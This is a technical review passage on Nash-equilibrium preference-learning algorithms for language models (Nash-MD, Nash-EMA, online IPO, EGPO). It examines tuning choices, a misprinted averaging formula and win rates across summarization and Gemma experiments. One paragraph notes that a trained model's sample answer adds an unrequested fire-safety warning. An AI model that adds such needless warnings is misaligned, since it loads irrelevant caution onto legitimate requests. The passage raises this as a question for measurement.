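The second study tuned RL differently from the other algorithms. The researchers compared RL models trained with six values of τ against the supervised fine-tuned model after 10,000 steps and chose one. They then selected settings for every other algorithm by its win rate against this fixed RL model, measured every 2,000 steps up to 30,000, for five values of τ and, where relevant, two values of β. Online IPO therefore had up to 75 combinations of τ and training length, and IPO-MD had up to 150 with β included.

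This selection favored algorithms that could beat the RL model, which stayed fixed. The RL model was itself chosen by its win rate against the fine-tuned starting model, which is a poor guide to the best candidate when nearly all of them almost always win. In the first study, RLHF and the β = 0.125 model beat the fine-tuned model 99.0% and 98.2% of the time, respectively, yet the β = 0.125 model beat RLHF in 59.8% of their direct comparisons.

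The 72.9% result shows that the selected Nash-MD-PG models beat this particular RL baseline, but not that playing a preference game is better than maximizing a reward. The methods differed in how their models were selected and in the accuracy of the preference model and reward model they learned from. Munos and colleagues make the same point about their own comparison with RLHF and state that they do not aim to show that any method is superior.

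After choosing the settings, Calandriello and colleagues trained new models and evaluated them on prompts not used for selection. This removes most of the inflation from picking a checkpoint that happened to do well on one set of prompts. The choice of settings may still favor some algorithms.

The comparison between Nash-MD-PG and online IPO is harder to interpret. The paper lists a sweep over τ from 0.1 to 10, but it reports τ = 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG, the value from the first study. Nash-MD-PG also had a learning rate of 0.00003, while all the other algorithms used 0.0001. The paper doesn't make clear how many combinations of settings the researchers tried for Nash-MD-PG, and a less thorough search could account for part of its deficit.

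Online IPO also used a τ 125 times as large as Nash-MD-PG's. Since its average gradient matches that of self-play at the same τ, a self-play run of Nash-MD-PG with τ = 1 would have been a natural control. If that run had matched online IPO, the settings would explain Nash-MD-PG's deficit, and if it had still lost, the lower noise of contrastive updates would be a likely reason. Without this run, the experiment doesn't establish why the selected online IPO setup worked better.

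Calandriello and colleagues interpret the wins of online IPO and IPO-MD as a sign that these two algorithms are closer to a Nash optimum than the others. The evidence is indirect. Distance from the equilibrium depends on the training preference model and on τ, but the algorithms did not all use the same τ, and PaLM 2's preferences differed from the training model's. An algorithm can also beat four others on average and still be easy for an opponent outside the study to exploit.

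The best-controlled evidence about the mixture comes from comparing online IPO with IPO-MD. The selected versions used the same loss, τ and learning rate, and differed mainly in the mixture weight used for sampling, which was 0 for online IPO and 0.125 for IPO-MD. Online IPO won 51.5% of its comparisons with IPO-MD, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the mixture gave no measurable benefit. The two checkpoints may have come from different stages of training, but the search for the best checkpoint was fair to both algorithms.

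This contrasts with the first study, where the same mixture weight led self-play by nine points. The second result is more reliable because it has three seeds per algorithm and separate tuning, but it concerns IPO-MD, which uses the mixture differently from Nash-MD-PG. The second study did not include Nash-MD-PG with β = 0, so its results don't show whether the original advantage was real.

The benefit of mixing may also depend on the other settings. In a further experiment with IPO-MD, Calandriello and colleagues varied β at a learning rate of 0.00003, lower than the one they had selected, and measured the win rate over RL after 12,000, 16,000 and 20,000 steps. They report that mixing improved performance most of the time. Mixing may therefore help when training is less well tuned and add little once the learning rate and stopping point are good, but a sweep of one algorithm at one learning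 rate is not enough to establish this.

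## Nash-EMA, which averages past weights

Fictitious play, described earlier, trains a policy against the average of all its predecessors, which requires storing them. Nash-EMA, the second algorithm from Munos and colleagues, instead trains the policy against a single network made by averaging the past versions' weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It uses an exponential moving average (EMA), in which older weights gradually count for less.

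The policy-gradient version, Nash-EMA-PG, takes the same training step as Nash-MD-PG but uses the averaged network as the opponent. Because this network is an ordinary language model, generating its response takes one forward pass per token and involves no intractable normalizer.

However, Nash-EMA keeps a third network in memory, alongside the policy and μ. For the seven-billion-parameter model considered earlier, this raises storage from 28 to 42 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The average usually needs more than two bytes per parameter, because one update typically changes a weight by less than about 0.2%, and the common 16-bit format bfloat16 loses changes that small.

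### The recursion and a misprint

Let θₜ be the policy's weights at step t. The moving average starts at θ̄₀ = θ₀ and follows

θ̄ₜ = (1 − γ) θₜ + γ θ̄ₜ₋₁

Munos and colleagues write β for both the decay rate (γ here) and the mixture weight of Nash-MD, but the two are different quantities. They have the same effect only at 0, which means self-play, and at 1, which means playing against the starting model. At 0.5, the mixture weight keeps the opponent halfway between the policy and μ in log-probability, while the decay rate averages over only the last few steps, which is almost self-play.

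The 2023 preprint and the 2024 conference version both call the definition recursive, yet they print

θ̄ₜ = (1 − γ) θₜ + γ θ₀

This formula uses the starting weights where the recursion needs the previous average. It still gives the right opponent at γ = 0 and γ = 1, so checking those two cases doesn't reveal the error.

The experimental results suggest that the runs did not use the formula as printed. With γ = 0.999, that formula would move the averaged network only 0.1% of the way from the starting weights to the current ones. The averaged network should then be almost indistinguishable from the starting model, but PaLM 2 preferred its summaries to the starting model's 97.7% of the time. The opponent during training would also have been practically μ, so the run should have resembled the β = 1 model, which beat RLHF in only 14.8% of comparisons. Instead, the last policy of the γ = 0.999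 run beat RLHF in 46.8%.

### How far back the average reaches

Applying the recursion T times gives

θ̄_T = γ^T θ₀ + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(T−s) θₛ, summed over s from 1 to T

In a long run, the average age of the weights in this sum is γ/(1 − γ) steps. Munos and colleagues tried three decay rates between 0 and 1 in runs of 10,000 steps and included the first two in their comparison of models:

| Decay rate γ | Long-run average age | Share of starting weights after 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
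|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 999 steps | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9995 | 1,999 steps | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 steps | 90% | 37% |

Fictitious play weights all past policies equally. After 10,000 steps, the latest 1,000 policies would make up 10% of its average, compared with 63% of the moving average at γ = 0.999. Giving less weight to weak early policies may help, but fictitious play's convergence proof is for the uniform average.

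If the weights move steadily in one direction, their moving average is close to the weights from about 1,000 or 2,000 steps earlier, so the opponent is roughly an old version of the policy. Averaging matters more when the weights oscillate, because the oscillations partly cancel.

### Averaging weights only approximates averaging policies

Fictitious play averages probabilities, Nash-MD averages log-probabilities, and Nash-EMA averages weights. A toy network with two weights, u and v, shows that the results can differ. It chooses response a with probability 1/(1 + exp(−uv)) and response b otherwise. Suppose one version has weights (2, 2) and chooses a 98.2% of the time, while another has weights (1, −1) and chooses it 26.9% of the time. Combining the two equally gives:

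| Quantity averaged | Probability of a | Algorithm that uses this kind of average |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 62.5% | Fictitious play |
| Log-probabilities, then normalized | 81.8% | Nash-MD, with μ as one of the two policies |
| Weights | 67.9% | Nash-EMA |

Averaging weights can change the policy even when all the averaged networks have the same one. Networks with weights (1, 3) and (3, 1) both choose *a* 95.3% of the time, but the network with their average weights, (2, 2), chooses it 98.2% of the time.

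Munos and colleagues describe the averaged network as a first-order approximation of the mixture of past policies. To see what this means, expand a response's probability around the average weights θ̄. The linear terms cancel because the differences θₛ − θ̄ average to zero. To leading order, the remaining error is

½ Σ wₛ (θₛ − θ̄)ᵀ H (θₛ − θ̄)

where wₛ is the share of version s in the average and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the probability at θ̄. Halving the distances between the versions therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. The approximation is good when the network's behavior changes almost linearly over the period the average covers.

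The same expansion works for log-probabilities, so all three averages agree to first order. At higher orders, there is no reason to expect the weight average to be closer to the mixture required by fictitious play than to the geometric mixture. For a tabular softmax policy with one logit per response, the weight average gives exactly the geometric mixture of the past policies.

Averaging weights also differs from mixing past policies when responses are long. If half the past versions write summaries as full sentences and half write lists, each sample from their mixture uses one style throughout, but a network with averaged weights may switch styles partway through.

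Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged network may not match the mixture. They expect a reasonable approximation based on earlier work in deep learning, but they do not measure the error for their own models.

### No convergence theorem, but an exact stationary point

Munos and colleagues do not prove that Nash-EMA converges. Their Theorem 1 covers only Nash-MD, and the guarantee for fictitious play assumes exact best responses to an exact average of policies.

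If the policy's weights in Nash-EMA stop changing, their moving average converges to them for any γ below 1, so the opponent becomes the same as the policy, as in self-play. For a tabular policy that gives every response some probability, the only stationary point is therefore the regularized equilibrium π*. Nash-MD-PG with a constant mixture weight instead settles at a slightly different policy. Averaging weights adds no error at π*, because the networks being averaged are identical.

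Training may not reach that point. An idealized calculation, not in the paper, shows how averaging can help. It uses the three-response cycle with win probabilities of 0.9, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1. At each update, the policy becomes the full regularized best reply to an exact moving average of past policies' probabilities.

Near the equilibrium, the best reply deviates 2.3 times as far as the average does, in a direction at right angles to the average's own deviation. By Pythagoras, each update therefore multiplies the average's distance from the equilibrium by

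√(γ² + 5.33 (1 − γ)²)

Without averaging (γ = 0), the updates spiral outward, as they did earlier for full best replies. Once γ exceeds about 0.68, the factor falls below 1 and the updates converge. Convergence becomes slow as γ approaches 1. Each update reduces the distance by about 7% at γ = 0.9, but by only 0.1% at γ = 0.999.

In this calculation, the latest policy stays 2.3 times as far from the equilibrium as the average, so the average would be the better policy to deploy. The result holds only near the equilibrium of one small game, and Nash-EMA-PG differs from the calculation because it averages weights and takes single gradient steps.

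### Results on summarization

Munos and colleagues included Nash-EMA-PG in their first summarization study, with the same τ and training length as the Nash-MD-PG models. They evaluated both the last policy and the averaged network for each of the two decay rates. The table gives the Nash-EMA policies' win rates as judged by PaLM 2, then their regularized payoffs under the preference model used in training.

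| Opponent and judge | Last policy, γ = 0.999 | Last policy, γ = 0.9995 | Averaged, γ = 0.999 | Averaged, γ = 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, PaLM 2 | 97.0% | 96.1% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| RLHF, PaLM 2 | 46.8% | 32.0% | 47.7% | 51.0% |
| Self-play, PaLM 2 | 44.5% | 36.2% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG with β = 0.125, PaLM 2 | 39.1% | 27.0% | 40.0% | 44.7% |
| RLHF, training payoff | 64.0% | 53.1% | 61.7% | 67.1% |
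| Self-play, training payoff | 41.8% | 33.8% | 36.3% | 45.0% |

The margins of error are at most ±2.3 points for PaLM 2 and ±3.2 points for the training payoff.

Munos and colleagues write that RLHF and the Nash-MD models with β up to 0.5 outperform all the Nash-EMA models. Their tables do not fully support this. In the PaLM 2 evaluation, the averaged network with γ = 0.9995 roughly tied with RLHF and with the Nash-MD-PG models at β = 0.25 (49.6%) and β = 0.5 (50.3%). Under the training payoff, all four Nash-EMA policies scored above RLHF, although the last policy with γ = 0.9995 led by less than the margin of error.

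Self-play is the more informative baseline because it is Nash-EMA with γ = 0. No Nash-EMA policy beat the self-play model under either judge. Only the averaged network with γ = 0.9995 came within the margin of a tie, and only under PaLM 2. These results show no sign that playing against the moving average improved on playing against the current policy, though the study trained only one model for each decay rate.

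### Was the approximation to blame?

Munos and colleagues suggest that the averaged weights may have approximated the mixture of past policies poorly. This could be true, but their results for γ = 0.9995 indicate another problem as well.

At the end of that run, the policy was training against the averaged network, which was also one of the evaluated models. The last policy's training payoff against this network was 37.3%, and PaLM 2 preferred its responses in 34.1% of their comparisons. Copying the opponent would have given 50%. So the policy was a poor reply to the opponent it had trained against, and a more faithful mixture would not necessarily have fixed that.

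One possible cause is noisy gradient steps, which can leave the last weights at a poor point, while averaging smooths out the fluctuations. A mismatch between the training and evaluation texts could also contribute. With γ = 0.999, the last policy did better, with a training payoff of 55.2% against its own average and a PaLM 2 win rate of 52.0%.

The opponent's slow change from the starting model may also matter. With γ = 0.9995, the starting model still made up most of the opponent's weight average after 1,000 steps, and training entirely against that model produced the weakest Nash-MD-PG policy. This fits the last policy's lower score at γ = 0.9995, but the averaged network did better at 0.9995 than at 0.999.

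Researchers could test the paper's explanation directly at this scale. A snapshot of the 770-million-parameter model takes about 1.5 gigabytes. With γ = 0.999, 30 snapshots taken 100 steps apart would cover about 95% of the average and need 46 gigabytes. Researchers could sample from these snapshots in proportion to their weights in the average, then compare a policy's win rate against them with its win rate against the averaged network. A large difference would show that the averaged network was a poor substitute for the snapshots. Training a second policy against the snapshots would show whether the substitution harmed learning.

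### A later use: the average as an anchor

The 2024 summarization study by Calandriello and colleagues included Nash-MD-PG but not Nash-EMA-PG. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* also omits Nash-EMA from its simulations, but it uses a moving average of weights for a different purpose.

The theoretical algorithm behind Nash Prox draws both responses from the current policy, so the opponent is not an average. Nash Prox, the practical version, uses the averaged network as the target of the second KL penalty. After each step, a fraction κ of the new weights enters the average, so κ corresponds to 1 − γ in Nash-EMA, and 1/κ acts as the effective number of inner steps.

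The averaged network has less to do in this role. It must stay close to recent policies, but it need not reproduce a mixture of them, and it only scores finished responses instead of generating its own. If training settles, the average converges to the policy and the gradient of the second penalty vanishes, so π* remains a stationary point. Nash Prox achieved the lowest payoff gap in the simulations described earlier, which supports using the average as an anchor but doesn't show whether it makes a good opponent.

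## Later language-model comparisons that include Nash-MD

The summarization studies did not settle whether the geometric mixture is a better training opponent than the current policy. Zhou and colleagues revisited the question in their 2025 paper introducing the extragradient algorithm EGPO. They trained a newer language model with each of six algorithms, including Nash-MD, Nash-MD-PG and self-play. Nash-MD won 52.7% of its comparisons with self-play, a lead too small to distinguish from chance, and 70.7% of those with Nash-MD-PG.

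### Six algorithms on one small model

The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter chat model from Google, on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers. All six runs started from this fine-tuned model, which also served as the reference policy μ. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. Each algorithm trained an adapter for ten passes over the prompts, with τ = 0.1 and responses of at most 64 tokens.

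Another copy of Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on public preference data, supplied the win probabilities and then judged the trained policies. Zhou and colleagues call its output the "ground truth" preference because it stands in for human annotators. The experiment therefore tests how well each algorithm optimizes a given preference function, but not whether people would prefer the results. The first summarization study showed that the choice of judge can matter a great deal.

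A sample answer in the paper's appendix illustrates the concern. The prompt asks how to design escape methods for a game about robbing a convenience store, and the Nash-MD model's answer opens with a warning about matches and fire, which the prompt doesn't mention. One answer doesn't establish a pattern, but an outside judge could have shown whether training rewarded such irrelevant warnings.

For Nash-MD-PG, the researchers used the TRL trainer, which mixes the two models' next-token distributions. They corrected the adapter bug in version 0.13.0, so this run did play against the mixture. For Nash-MD they wrote their own trainer, which stays closer to the exact update. For each prompt it draws two candidate responses y and y' and an opponent's response z from the mixture. It then minimizes

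(ρ(y, y') − [P(y ≻ z) − P(y' ≻ z)]/τ)²

where ρ(y, y') is the difference between the candidates' log ratios, as in IPO. If y beats z 70% of the time and y' beats it 40% of the time, the target for ρ is 0.3/0.1 = 3. The loss is then lowest when the odds of y relative to y' are about 20 times their value under μ.

In theory, the candidates should come uniformly from all possible responses. The trainer approximates this by sampling from the current policy at a temperature of 2, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position. A temperature of 2 reduces the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to its square root, so a token that was 81 times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely.

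Both versions used a mixture weight of β = 0.125, the best value in the first summarization study. The listed settings do not include how the custom trainer samples from the mixture. If it also mixes token by token, the error is probably smaller than at τ = 0.008. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium's KL divergence from μ is at most 5. Near the equilibrium, rejection sampling would therefore need fewer than two attempts on average to correct the token-level samples.

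### Win rates and their uncertainty

The researchers saved a checkpoint after every epoch, kept the two from each algorithm with the highest win rates over μ, and compared the selected checkpoints directly. The last two columns of the table below show averages over the four checkpoint pairings for each pair of algorithms.

| Algorithm | Best win rate over μ | Nash-MD's win rate against it | Nash-MD-PG's win rate against it |
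|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | 45.3% | 26.2% |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | 71.9% | 47.8% | 32.0% |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | – | 29.3% |
| Self-play with broad sampling | 72.8% | 52.7% | 31.5% |
| Online IPO | 66.8% | 61.1% | 38.5% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 70.7% | – |

"Self-play with broad sampling" is online mirror descent, which the paper labels Online IPO 1. It uses the same loss and candidate responses as the custom Nash-MD trainer, but its opponent is the current policy. The "Online IPO" row is the ordinary version, which draws both responses from the current policy.

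The paper gives no error ranges. Each win rate averages 1,000 pairs of responses, ten for each of 100 prompts. If the pairs were independent wins or losses, the 95% margin would be ±3.1 points. The actual margin could be smaller, because the judge returns probabilities, or larger, because responses to the same prompt tend to do well or badly together. The paper reports 60 checkpoints, ten for each of six algorithms, so each algorithm was trained once. Averaging four pairings adds little information because both checkpoints of an algorithm come from the same run.

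By this rough standard, Nash-MD clearly beat online IPO and Nash-MD-PG. It lost to EGPO by a margin somewhat larger than the sampling error. Its results against self-play and Magnetic Preference Optimization were too close to show which method was better.

Zhou and colleagues see non-transitive preferences in these results, because Magnetic Preference Optimization has a lower win rate over μ than Nash-MD but beats Nash-MD directly. The two win rates over μ differ by only one point, well within sampling error, and both algorithms beat μ, so there is no cycle. The models rank in a consistent order by their averages: EGPO, Magnetic Preference Optimization, Nash-MD, self-play, online IPO, Nash-MD-PG and μ.

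### The mixture against self-play, again

The comparison between Nash-MD and self-play isolates the opponent better than the first summarization study did. The two runs shared the loss, τ, learning rate, training length and method of sampling candidates, and neither had settings of its own apart from the mixture weight. Three experiments have now compared β = 0.125 with a self-play counterpart:

| Study | Algorithm with the mixture | Judge | Runs per algorithm | Win rate over self-play |
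|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | Nash-MD-PG | PaLM 2 | 1 | 59.2% |
| Calandriello and colleagues | IPO-MD | PaLM 2 | 3 | 48.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Nash-MD with a squared loss | Training preference model | 1 | 52.7% |

In the first study, the lead under the training preference was smaller and closer to the newer result. These numbers are compatible with a small benefit from the mixture or none, although the first study's nine-point lead is an outlier.

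The win rates over μ after each epoch give a little more detail:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 56.7 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| Self-play | 55.5 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 70.7 |
| EGPO | 62.5 | 70.3 | 74.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 77.4 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
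| Nash-MD-PG | 53.3 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 54.3 | 55.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.2 | 53.1 |

Self-play peaked after six epochs and then declined, while Nash-MD kept rising almost without interruption. A single pair of runs can easily produce this pattern by chance, and the curves differ by at most 2.2 points in the last four epochs. The pattern would fit the theory that a constant mixture weight dampens circling, but the damping at β = 0.125 is weak.

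The study tried only one nonzero mixture weight, so it can't show whether an intermediate value is best. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* has a result relevant to the other end of the range, although for a different algorithm. It compares two-billion-parameter Gemma models trained with and without self-play on the same number of prompts. According to GPT-4o, the self-play model beat the fine-tuned starting model in 79.5% of comparisons and lost 9.6%, while the model trained without self-play won 30.1% and lost 15.7%. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting to a fixed opponent. This agrees with the poor results for β = 1 in the first summarization study. However, the self-play run also renewed the reference policy, which loosened the KL penalty, so the opponent may not explain the whole difference.

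### Why Nash-MD did so much better than Nash-MD-PG

In theory, Nash-MD and Nash-MD-PG converge to the same policy when they share τ and a constant β, so the 70.7% win rate probably reflects how far each run had progressed after ten epochs. Nash-MD-PG hardly learned, as its win rate over μ stayed between 52.0% and 55.2%. In the first summarization study, Nash-MD-PG models beat their starting model about 98% of the time.

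Zhou and colleagues present the result as an advantage of their single-step loss over nested optimization, in which each iteration has to solve an inner problem approximately. The comparison doesn't isolate that advantage, because several other aspects of training differed too:

- The custom trainer updates two candidates per prompt and compares both with the opponent's response. It thus uses three responses and two preference judgements, while Nash-MD-PG uses two responses and one judgement.
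- The custom trainer samples unusual responses more often, and the policy gradient rarely sees them.
- The squared loss is contrastive, which can reduce noise in the gradient.

Other pairs of algorithms in the same study help to separate these effects:

| Change | Win rate after the change |
|---|---|
| From Nash-MD-PG to online IPO, which also removes the mixture | 61.5% |
| From online IPO to self-play with broad sampling and a separate opponent | 58.5% |
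| From that self-play to Nash-MD, which adds the mixture | 52.7% |
| From that self-play to EGPO, which adds a trial update | 57.2% |

The mixture had the smallest effect of the four, and switching to a contrastive loss had the largest. The switch needed no extra data because online IPO also uses two responses and one judgement per prompt.

In the second summarization study, online IPO beat Nash-MD-PG 62.1% of the time, but different settings could have explained its lead. Here both algorithms used the same τ and learning rate, and online IPO still won 61.5% of the time. A plausible reason is that its updates are less noisy. All the runs used the AdamW optimizer, with which the learning rate largely determines the size of each update. Noisy updates partly cancel out, so a method with a noisier gradient makes less progress at the same learning rate.

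That result doesn't show that Nash-MD-PG would still lose with tuned settings. All six algorithms used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the description of the experiment mentions no search over settings for any of them. The second summarization study used a rate 60 times as high for Nash-MD-PG, though with a different model and training setup. When a run barely moves from its starting point, another learning rate should be tried before drawing conclusions about the algorithm.

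In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard by drawing no conclusions about online DPO or SPPO (another self-play algorithm). They had tuned only the learning rate for these baselines, and both ended up performing worse than the starting model.

Step size can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* reports three runs of the self-play algorithm INPO at each of four settings on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. With a step eight times as large and a KL penalty one quarter as strong, INPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, dropped from 53.7% to 30.2%. The standard deviation between runs with the same settings was between 0.4 and 2.9 points. Variation of that size could account for Nash-MD's whole lead over self-play,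 and poorly chosen settings could account for a much larger gap, such as Nash-MD-PG's.

### Whether faster convergence rates gave better models

EGPO has the best worst-case rate of the algorithms in the study and also produced the best model. It reached 74.4% over μ after three epochs, more than Nash-MD achieved in ten. This outcome appears to match what the theory predicts.

However, EGPO's theoretical advantage comes from its tolerance for larger steps, and the researchers gave both algorithms the same learning rate. In their exact simulations, self-play performed about as well as EGPO at the larger values of τ, including 0.1, the largest tested and the value used for the language model.

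The timing of the lead also suggests another cause. EGPO was already seven points ahead of self-play after one epoch, when both policies were still close to μ. EGPO's trial update should have changed the opponent only slightly at that stage, making its policy update nearly the same as self-play's. The early lead could instead come from a larger effective step or more samples per update. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that EGPO uses two consecutive iterations for each policy update, so an equal number of epochs doesn't guarantee equal computation or data per update. Self-play runs with a higher learning rate and twice as many samples would help settle the question.

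For Magnetic Preference Optimization, the link between theory and results is even weaker. Its win rate over μ stayed below 59% for six epochs, jumped to 71.9% in the seventh, and fell to 66.3% by the tenth. The jump may have followed a renewal of the reference policy. If so, the algorithm was no longer solving the same regularized game as Nash-MD, and we can't tell from their win rates which one converged faster.

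Win rate measures convergence only indirectly because it leaves out the KL penalty. A policy can raise its win rate by incurring a larger penalty than the equilibrium policy does. Reporting each checkpoint's KL divergence would have let readers calculate regularized payoffs.

### The cost of another test

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* includes Nash-MD in a small simulated game but, for practical reasons, omits it from the language-model experiments, which use a four-billion-parameter Gemma model. The paper estimates that Nash-MD would have taken on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, about five days on eight GPUs, and identifies sampling from the mixture as the main bottleneck. Daniele Calandriello and Michal Valko, two of the researchers who introduced Nash-MD, co-wrote the paper, so the omission was not due to unfamiliarity with the method.

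The estimate applies to existing implementations. Fast generation software usually runs one model at a time, which doesn't suit a mixture of two. The extra forward passes alone would slow training much less, so better software could probably remove much of the slowdown.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also argue, in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, that the theoretical guarantees for Nash-MD's approximate sampling are unclear. Their main experiments compare their algorithm with iterative DPO, SPPO and INPO, none of which needs a mixture.

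A convincing test of the mixture would need repeated runs. If win rates between independently trained models vary by about three points, as in the second summarization study, it would take about five pairs of runs to distinguish a true advantage of 2.7 points from chance at the 95% level. At 1,000 GPU-hours each, the five Nash-MD runs alone would take 5,000 GPU-hours for a single mixture weight, not counting any search for a learning rate.
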